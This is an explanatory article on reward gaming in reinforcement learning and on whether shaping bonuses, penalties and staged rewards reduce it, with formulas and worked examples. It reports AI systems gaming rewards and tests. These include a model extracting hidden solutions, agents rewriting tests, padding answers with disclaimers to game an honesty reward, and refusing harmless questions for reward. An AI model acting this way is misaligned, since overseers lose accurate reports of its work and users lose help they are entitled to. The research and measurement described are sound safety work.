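# Whether auxiliary feedback and staged reward shaping reduce reward gaming in reinforcement learning

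## What is reward gaming, and what kinds of guidance might reduce it?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use these methods to train game players, robots and, at scale since 2022, large language models. Reward gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, occurs when the program raises its reward through behaviour that does not serve its designers' goal, or that harms it. Some proposed remedies leave the reward as it is and add guidance during training, such as bonuses, marks for intermediate steps, penalties, or more information about the surroundings. Whether this guidance makes gaming less common depends a good deal on what it changes.

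### States, actions and return

A reinforcement learner is always in some state, its current situation, such as a chess position or the joint angles of a robot arm. It picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts that rule. For language models, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the state to be the prompt plus the text written so far, the action to be the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy to be the model itself. The reward usually arrives only once the text is complete, for instance one point if the final answer is correct.

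The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.60. Language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1, so a correct answer receives the same reward however long it took to write. Because returns vary by chance, researchers compare policies by expected return, written J, which is the average over many runs.

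No learner of any size compares all policies. It tries actions, often at random at first, and shifts towards those that led to reward. Its final policy therefore depends both on which policy scores best and on which ones it came across.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward measures what designers want, but they can seldom train on it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives several general reasons. For example, a robot sees only part of the office it has to clean, and a convenient measure may track the goal only until a system optimises it. The amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may correlate with how well it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain. Designers therefore train on a proxy reward, a signal that stands in for the true one.

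*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares three common forms of the same problem in language models. A reward model that predicts human preferences reduces many considerations to one number, and language models learn to raise it with an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An AI judge passes its blind spots on to the model being trained. Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, are objective but narrow, since they don't assess how the model reached the answer.

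*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small example of reward gaming, in which a robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or drop a rug over it. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor reads as clean, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. They earned nearly the same proxy reward, 24.0 for hiding dirt and 23.9 for delivering it, but their true rewards were zero and 3.6. A neural network then trained on the proxy reward in a single layout hid dirt and delivered none.

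Much larger systems behave in comparable ways. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same test set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the cheating included extracting hidden solutions. METR tested the model after training, so this is only indirect evidence about what the training reward encouraged.

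### When is gaming possible at all?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the question in mathematical form. Write J₁ for expected return under the proxy and J₂ for expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

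A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy in a given set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no two policies in the set allow this, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the other two rooms clean, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the pair is no longer hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

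The conflict returns if the robot's policy can be stochastic, meaning that it may choose actions with probabilities. Under that second proxy, a robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6, and its true return is also 0.6. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores only 0.5, but its true return is 1.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically.

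The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two rewards never conflict, and neither is constant. Then one policy is best under both and one is worst under both, and tossing between them with different weights can give any return in between. Any other policy π ties with one such mixture under the first reward and with one under the second. If those two mixtures had different weights, a mixture halfway between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the weights agree for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For policies without memory, the proof instead uses the fact that return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, but the conclusion is the same.

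The theorem holds even among policies that score close to the best on the proxy. For a finite set of policies, however, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions where neither function is constant and the two are not equivalent.

The theorem also applies to guidance given as extra reward, because a proxy plus a bonus is another proxy. Gaming remains possible unless the bonus happens to correct the ranking of every policy, so any argument for guidance has to be about how likely gaming is. Skalse and colleagues leave room for such an argument, warning that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. They conclude that prevention has to come from restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation.

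Their definition is also strict in that it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even when the only conflict involves an elaborate, beneficial behaviour that scores low on the proxy and that a learner would be unlikely to find. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, called this condition too restrictive and proposed a threshold instead. Under their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs and describes it as less strict. It seems more practical for judging guidance, because it concerns the policy that optimisation produces and ignores pairs of policies that would not arise in practice. However, whether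 a proxy counts as hackable then depends on the choice of reference policy.

### Kinds of guidance

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by what they do to the original reward R. Some add a term F, so that the learner trains on R + F while researchers still judge it on R. Others replace R, redistribute it over the steps of a task, or leave it unchanged and act on the policy, the learning update or the choice of tasks. Replacing R means choosing a new proxy, whereas most of what people call guidance keeps the old proxy and supplements it.

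A shaping term is an extra reward for progress. Only four cells in Osei's grid hold dirt, so a robot that wanders at random gets too little reward to learn from. Osei therefore also rewarded it for moving closer to the next patch of dirt or to the bin. In language models, shaping terms typically reward a suitable length, a required format or a certain style.

Process rewards score the intermediate steps of a solution. They are used because an outcome reward scores only the final result, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument that end in the same line can get the same score. The step scores come from human annotators, automatic estimates, or a process reward model, which is a second model trained to score steps.

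A penalty aimed at an exploit takes reward away when the learner does a specific thing the designers already know about. Osei penalized the robot for each rug and for any dirt it still carried at the end. A penalty can also depend on a model's internal activity instead of its visible behaviour. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) penalizes a language model using a probe, a detector that works from this internal activity.

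Extra observations, such as a second camera angle, give the learner more information about its situation without changing any rewards. It isn't obvious in advance whether this will reduce reward gaming or increase it. Amodei and colleagues suggested the opposite measure, hiding from the learner how its reward is produced so that it cannot work out how to exploit the process.

Designers can also cap the reward or flatten its curve at the top, so that very high scores bring little more. A cap removes the incentive to chase rare, enormous payoffs, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt.

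Staging means introducing, reweighting or removing any of these on a schedule or according to the learner's progress. ThinkPrune, a method Yang and colleagues describe, gives no reward to answers over a length limit and tightens the limit from one round of training to the next. Bahrpeyma counts a reward as staged only if the rule behind it changes, as when the designer halves a bonus after a thousand episodes. A bonus that depends on the robot's distance from the bin is not staged, because its value varies all the time but its rule is constant.

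### What guidance could change

Suppose a learner with guidance games less than one without. There are three quite different explanations.

The guidance may have changed which policy scores best. A large enough penalty for each rug makes hiding dirt score worse than not hiding it, no matter how long the robot trains or how capable it is. This is the most durable kind of protection, but it covers only the exploits that the penalty applies to.

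It may instead have changed which policy the learner finds first. In Osei's grid the two hand-written policies are nearly tied on the final sensor count, so the proxy hardly separates them. But dropping a rug takes one action, and a robot that presses buttons at random will soon do it. Delivery requires going to the dirt, picking it up, going to the bin and putting it down. Discounting also favors hiding dirt, because a robot that skips the walk to the bin collects its next point sooner. Guidance that leads the learner through the delivery steps early on could give honest cleaning a head start without changing what either policy earns. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged by definition, so if it works at all, it must work this way, leaving aside changes of speed. This protection is also more fragile, because a head start that is enough for a small learner may not be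 enough for a stronger one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observed that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses.

The third possibility is that the guidance only slowed training, so the learner had little chance to game its reward. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a nine-billion-parameter model's rate of peeking at forbidden answers from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, while honest solving fell to zero. If a bonus only stretched those ten updates to a hundred, a researcher who stopped at update twenty would report a large reduction in gaming. Delay has some value, since limiting optimisation is one of the two defences that Skalse and colleagues recommend, but a designer can get the same effect without the guidance by stopping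 training earlier.

Experiments often don't separate these explanations. Osei's improved robot stopped hiding dirt under rugs, but the penalty wasn't the only difference in its training. Half of every training batch came from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning, and it trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the unaided robot. The penalty changed the reward for hiding dirt, and the demonstrations changed what the robot experienced early in training, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

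### Gaming the reward and gaming the guidance

A learner can exploit guidance that carries reward, and this is easily confused with gaming the original reward, as the best-known case of reward gaming shows. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a learner that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race. OpenAI treats the game's score as the proxy reward, so in its account the boat was gaming the original reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same case as bad shaping, with the targets as a bonus meant to lead the boat towards the finish.

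The remedy depends on whether the targets are guidance or the reward itself. If they are guidance, the designer can remove them and still have a reward for finishing, whereas removing them when they are the reward leaves no reward at all. A fair test of guidance therefore has to specify in advance which signal is the original reward, then look for exploits of each signal separately.

Yang and colleagues argue that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer openings. The second claim needs some care, since Osei's robot completely gamed a single sensor count. As a recent example of the first, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheatBench*, briefly and second-hand, that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned, among other things, to game an honesty reward by piling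 on disclaimers. If the honesty reward was added to a reward for the task, then guidance against one kind of bad behaviour produced another, and the total reward would have gone up regardless.

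## How does gaming grow during training, and how is a reduction measured?

At first, the proxy reward and the true reward usually rise together, because an untrained policy can improve in many ways that raise both. Once the easy improvements run out, the proxy reward keeps climbing while the true reward levels off and then falls. Researchers call training past that point over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues attribute this divergence in language models to optimisation pushing the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. In an experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the proxy reward kept rising during reinforcement learning while the model won a shrinking share of comparisons with its own starting version.

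### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

To draw the curve, researchers need the true reward at many points in training, and human labels on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, whose score defines the true reward in this set-up. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

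They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y written by the optimised policy π

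The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely have given, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The distance in their formulas is its square root, d = √KL. The fitted gold scores are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where the starting policy scores zero. The constants α and β take different values for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how quickly the gains wear off. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

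For best-of-n, the number of draws alone fixes the distance. Rank all possible answers by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n lands at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, a result that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives with the same integral. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score develops like this:

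| Answers drawn (n) | KL in nats | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four, even though its proxy score is much higher. The peak is at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

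Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score held up longer. Policy size made little difference in this comparison. A policy of six billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score. However, only two sizes were tested, and Gao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues that found abrupt changes in behaviour in some other environments.

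A gap between the two scores doesn't necessarily mean the true reward will fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of true reward. The gap widens, but the true reward never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their experiments to the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping. A widening gap is therefore fairly weak evidence of gaming, and a falling true reward is much stronger evidence.

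The formulas have held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had no clean rule. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Past K ≈ log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may reduce true reward. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

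These results depend on a gold model that is itself a neural network. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The same pattern also doesn't always appear. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every true reward by the same constant, which ranks all answers correctly and causes no decline. It cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

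### A geometric explanation, and a safe place to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the fall without any reward model. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then it has to move along that face.

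A cleaning robot like Osei's can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose the robot starts idle and can divide its time between delivering dirt and hiding it. A full day of delivering gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while a full day of hiding gives a proxy reward of 1.2 and a true reward of −0.2. The proxy rises fastest when the robot does more of both, with slightly more hiding. The true reward rises too, reaching about 0.35 when the robot has no idle time left. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing delivery with hiding, which takes the proxy from 1.11 to 1.20 and the true reward from 0.35 to −0.20.

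The sliding phase can be detected from how fast the proxy reward rises. Each unit of movement adds 1.56 to the proxy reward until the robot's idle time runs out, and only 0.14 afterwards. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. While the proxy rises at sin θ times its full rate or faster, no true reward within that angle can fall. Below that rate, at least one would fall, so training stops. For the robot, the angle is about 61 degrees and the threshold is about 88% of the full rate. The rule halts training when the idle time runs out, because the rate then drops to 9%.

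The researchers tested this on small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, trees and randomly generated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often a proxy written by an engineer would fail, because the researchers drew the pairs of rewards at random and blended them.

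However, the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because it stops as soon as any candidate true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The designer also has to know a bound on the angle, and if the real angle exceeds that bound, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also only chooses where to stop along the path that training on the proxy takes. The robot stops at 0.35, although a full day of honest delivery would be worth 1. Guidance that changed the path could do better than any stopping rule, so early stopping is a natural benchmark for such guidance.

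### Slower learning looks like less gaming

To tell whether guidance prevents gaming or only delays it, researchers have to compare runs that are equally far along the curve, as well as runs of equal length. Suppose a researcher trains one learner without guidance, one with bonus A, and one with bonus B. The proxy reward excludes the bonus, because otherwise a guided run would score higher just for collecting it. The numbers below are invented.

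| Run | Training steps | Distance d | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 200 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| No guidance | 300 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| No guidance | 400 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Bonus A | 400 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Bonus A | 800 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Bonus B | 400 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

After 400 steps, the true reward is 0.55 with bonus A and 0.70 with bonus B, against 0.25 without guidance. But bonus A has only halved the speed of learning. At a proxy reward of 0.60, or at a distance of 1.5, its true reward is the same as in the unaided run, and by 800 steps it has reached the same bad policy. Bonus B does reduce gaming, since its true reward is 0.70 where the unaided run has 0.45 at the same proxy reward and the same distance. That is also higher than any true reward the table shows for the unaided run, so the researcher could not have got the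 same result by stopping that run early.

Comparing at equal steps is still useful because it shows what a designer gets for a fixed amount of computing, but it can't distinguish preventing gaming from delaying it. Even bonus B needs a longer run, because the table doesn't show what happens once its proxy reward reaches 0.90.

Comparisons at equal KL distance can also mislead. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods. Guidance can cause a similar distortion. A bonus for a certain layout, for example, may add distance by changing almost every answer without changing its substance. Where comparisons at equal distance and at equal proxy reward disagree, a researcher should show the whole curves and look for the reason.

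Designers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of this penalty. The penalty's effect therefore resembled early stopping, and was much like that of bonus A. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found that early stopping guided by a detector of reward gaming gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

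The runs must also start from the same policy, because a small difference in earlier training could easily outweigh the effect of a bonus. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles in the form of two program files, one for the solution and one for its test. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could cheat by rewriting the puzzle or the test. When they trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not learned to cheat and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were gamed. Reinforcement learning then led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation.

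How often researchers measure gaming also matters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of models trained on lists of grading criteria, compared the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps. Gaming set in late, and scores taken only at the end would not have shown the decline during training. An experiment that stops before gaming starts can't show much about whether a method prevents it.

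### Counting gamed answers

Without a gold model, researchers have to decide which behaviour counts as gaming. For coding agents, they usually use held-out tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents visible tests that check each feature of a program separately and held back tests that combine the features. It measures gaming as the difference between the two pass rates. All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, yet the gap remained, and it was larger for smaller models. This measure is objective and easy to apply, but an honest mistake in combining two features also widens the gap.

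Held-out tests also miss some gaming. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, an agent three times exploited a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Human inspection can catch gaming that tests miss, but the researchers read only the solutions that a language model or an automatic check had flagged. They assumed the rest were honest, so they would have missed any gaming that neither method flagged.

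When a language model judges whether an agent is gaming its reward, the measured rate of gaming depends on the threshold. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repair tasks, gives each repair attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt at gaming, and a score of at least 0.85 counts as an exploit. An exploit is successful only if the agent also obtained the reward. A bonus could therefore reduce successful exploits without reducing gaming attempts, for instance by making the agent less competent.

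The choice of judge can reverse the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored models with a panel of three judges from other model families to avoid depending on the judge used in training. Judges that applied the grading criteria preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without the criteria preferred the model before it. The criteria had left out important kinds of failure, and applying them more strictly could not reveal the omission.

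Some researchers avoid judges by building tasks where gaming can always be detected. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, an answer counts as gamed if it passes the test but gets the arithmetic wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in games and records whether an agent uses them. These counts are exact, but they cover only the exploits the designers thought of.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how much of the gaming comes from training itself. They trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused, and for borderline questions it paid more for refusing than for answering. A much larger model then judged which answers were gamed, for example because the trained model had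 refused a harmless question. The researchers report two rates:

- the reward hacking rate, the share of all the trained model's answers that are gamed
- the newly rewarded failure rate, the same share among only those answers that earn more proxy reward than the starting model's answer to the same question

Suppose 80 of 200 answers are gamed, and 100 of the 200 earn more proxy reward than before, including 60 of the gamed ones. The reward hacking rate, the share of all answers that are gamed, is 40%. The newly rewarded failure rate, the share of answers with increased reward that are gamed, is 60%. The second rate is higher because gamed answers were more likely than the others to gain reward. Yao and colleagues found this pattern under several rewards and model sizes, and concluded that training had created new failures.

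That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the starting model's answer to the same question may also have been gamed but earned less reward, and the measure doesn't rule this out. The measure does have an advantage for judging guidance, because a bonus that merely halves the number of improved answers lowers the overall rate but doesn't change the newly rewarded failure rate. If honest gains come early in training and gamed ones late, a model that learns slowly will still look better on both rates, so the measure doesn't replace a comparison at equal proxy reward.

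The judge also scored answers from 0 to 10. Under the simplest reward, the reward hacking rate fell from 42.6% in the smallest model to 18.3% in the largest, but 54.9% of the largest model's answers scored lower than those it had given before reinforcement learning. The hacking rate alone therefore leaves out most of the decline in quality.

To test guidance directly, Yao and colleagues added two terms to a reward that already compared answers with a reference solution: a bonus for naming things visible in the image and a penalty for unsupported words, both checked by keyword. Gaming became more common at all four model sizes, rising from 25.5% to 27.7% in the smallest. On a chart-reading task, they instead had a vision model check whether answers matched the image, and gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, which is plausible, but the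 task changed along with the checker. The main test set also contained only 320 questions, so the smallest model's 2.2-point rise is about seven answers, and the agreement across four sizes is more persuasive than any single difference.

Rates from separate studies are harder still to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling them and asks that every report state the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. It is better to compare related models on identical tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The benchmark's report calls this strong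 evidence that such training is associated with more gaming, but *EvalSafetyGap* calls it only suggestive.

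## Can a shaping bonus change which policy scores best?

A reduction in gaming is most likely to last when the guidance has changed which policy scores best. An ordinary bonus can do that, but not always as the designer intended. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave a program learning to ride a bicycle a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect the bonus repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of bonus that avoids this failure because it never changes which policies score best. For the same reason, a gaming policy that already scores best without the bonus will still score best with it.

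### Why the bonus cancels out

The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential. For a cleaning robot, the potential might rise as the robot gets closer to the bin. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Moving towards the bin usually earns a bonus, and moving away costs something. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies under R + F are exactly the best policies under the original reward R, whatever potential the designer chooses.

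To see why, follow a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The learner gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and loses the same discounted amount on leaving it, and likewise for each later state. After n steps, the bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues, leaving −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, which no action can change, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

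A learner can still earn a bonus on single steps. With γ = 0.9, a learner that stands still forever in a state with a potential of −1 earns a bonus of 0.1 at every step. After discounting, those bonuses add up to 1, but any other policy that starts there also collects 1, so the bonus gives standing still no advantage. Bahrpeyma makes the same point about loops, correcting a common claim that they earn no bonus.

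A potential-based term shifts every policy's return equally, so the theorem applies to the whole ranking of policies, not only the best one. Switching from one policy to another changes the proxy return by the same amount with or without the term. Adding the term therefore can't make a hackable pair of rewards unhackable, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, or an unhackable pair hackable.

Research on shaping tends to treat this property as a form of safety. But as Bahrpeyma points out, the theorem assumes that the original reward is the correct objective. If a policy scores best by exploiting a loophole in that reward, it will still score best after shaping. Bahrpeyma also argues that the question of preserving the original objective doesn't arise when a language model trains on a learned reward model, because nobody observes the objective directly. The true reward is indeed unobserved, but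 a designer can still treat the reward model's score as R and add a potential-based term to it. If flattery earned the highest score before the term was added, it will still earn the highest score afterward.

### Are other bonuses unsafe?

People often overstate the theorem's converse. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a designer can also multiply the reward by a positive number, but any other change may lead to worse policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

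Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B, and a bonus adds 0.3 more on the left route than on the right. If the right route earns 0.1 more of the original reward, the bonus makes the left route score best even though it is the worse route. A potential-based term avoids this because its total depends only on the two end points and the number of steps, so it adds the same amount to both routes.

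But a bonus that changes the best policy in one task may not change it in the designer's task. As Bahrpeyma explains, the converse means only that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe for every possible way the environment could respond to actions. When the task is known, more changes are harmless. For instance, reducing the reward for an action that was already a poor choice doesn't change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

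If an exploit scores best, a designer who wants to stop it by adding a reward needs one that is not potential-based. Osei's penalty for dropping rugs over dirt was not potential-based.

### A cheat that stays ahead

This example, with invented numbers, shows what a potential-based term can and can't do. A learner with γ = 0.9 can cheat, which earns a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode, or work honestly, which earns a reward of 1 on the third step. Honest work has a discounted return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so cheating scores higher under the proxy.

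To encourage honest work, the designer sets the potential to 0 at the start, 0.5 after one honest step, 0.8 after two, and 0 at the end of the episode.

| Honest step | Potential before and after | Original reward | Bonus F | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.8 → 0 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.162 |

The last column still adds up to 0.81. Cheating starts and ends at a potential of 0, so it gets no bonus and still earns 1. More than half of the honest return now comes on the first step, which may help the learner discover honest work, but a learner that compares both options accurately will cheat.

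Potential-based shaping is more promising when honest work already scores best under the proxy. If the reward for honest work were 1.5, honest work would be worth about 1.22 and would beat cheating. A learner might still cheat for a long time because it found the quick reward first. Shaping could then bring a lasting improvement, since further training would reinforce the honest policy. Before using it, a designer would want to know whether the gaming policy is the best one under the proxy or only the easiest to find, which is often hard to establish. In CoastRunners, the circling boat outscored human players, which suggests that circling would still outscore an ordinary race under any potential-based term.

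In language-model training, the discount factor γ is usually 1, so a correct answer may earn the same reward whether the model works it out or copies it from a leaked solution. Potential-based shaping preserves such ties. A model that has learned to solve problems honestly would therefore gain nothing by switching to copying, provided that its honest answers are always correct. If they're correct only 90% of the time, copying earns more on average.

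### Shaping as a starting guess

How much can a head start achieve? For a simple class of learners there is an exact answer. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for the return from taking each action a in each state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

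Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. In the second learner's update, the next state's estimate adds an extra γΦ(s′) and the current state's estimate subtracts an extra Φ(s), for a total of F, the bonus the first learner receives. The two learners therefore make identical corrections throughout training if they have the same experience.

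The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses by comparing actions. Most common rules for choosing actions work this way, including taking the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random actions. In a table, a potential-based bonus therefore has the same effect as a set of initial estimates, which experience gradually overwrites.

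The cheat-or-work example shows how long that can take. Suppose the learner chooses between cheating and honest work only at the start of an episode. Its learning rate is 0.1, all its estimates begin at zero, and it breaks ties at random. With the bonus, one honest episode raises the estimate for honest work to 0.045, and the learner then prefers it. Without the bonus, the final reward moves back through the table one step per episode, so the estimate for honest work at the start doesn't change until the third honest episode. The chance that the learner prefers honest work before it first cheats is therefore one in two with the bonus and one in eight without it.

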